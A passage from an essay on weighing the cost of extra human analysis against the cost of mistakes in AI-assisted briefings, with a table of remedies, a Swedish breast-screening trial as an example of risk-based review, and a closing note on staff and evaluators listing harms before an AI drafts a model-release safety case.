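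A manager can judge whether extra analysis is worth paying for by dividing its cost by the chance that it will improve the decision, then comparing the result with the cost of a mistake. For example, an extra $1,600 of analysis with a 1 per cent chance of preventing a mistake is worth it if the mistake would cost more than $160,000. Settling the disagreement about the supplier was worth about $5,600, enough to pay for one analyst to go first but not for three full analyses.

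| Remedy | Rough extra cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against, with named minority views | Minutes | Any briefing a manager will act on |
| Random check of 20 statements | About two hours | Every month, for each kind of briefing |
| Analyst forms a view first | Up to 16 hours in Siddique's example | Costly decisions with time to think |
| Named dissenter who can delay a decision | Part of a senior salary, plus delays | Decisions that are hard to reverse |
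| Three analysts and a machine working separately | About 100 hours in Siddique's example | Rare decisions where a mistake could be disastrous |

Breast cancer screening shows that an organisation can greatly reduce people's workload by having them check the riskiest cases most closely. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software scored each scan for risk. Most scans then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and the riskiest still went to two. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Companies have no tested risk score for their briefings, and a machine can't flag what it has missed. But managers usually know before work starts how much harm a mistake would do, so companies can sort briefings on that basis.

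An AI laboratory's release of a new model belongs in the last row of the table. Staff could list the ways the model might cause harm before any AI drafts the safety case, and the evaluators embedded at some companies could make their own list from the same records. Neither list will help much if the release date leaves only a few days to write it, because people short of time do better with the machine's draft but are then more likely to miss whatever it left out.
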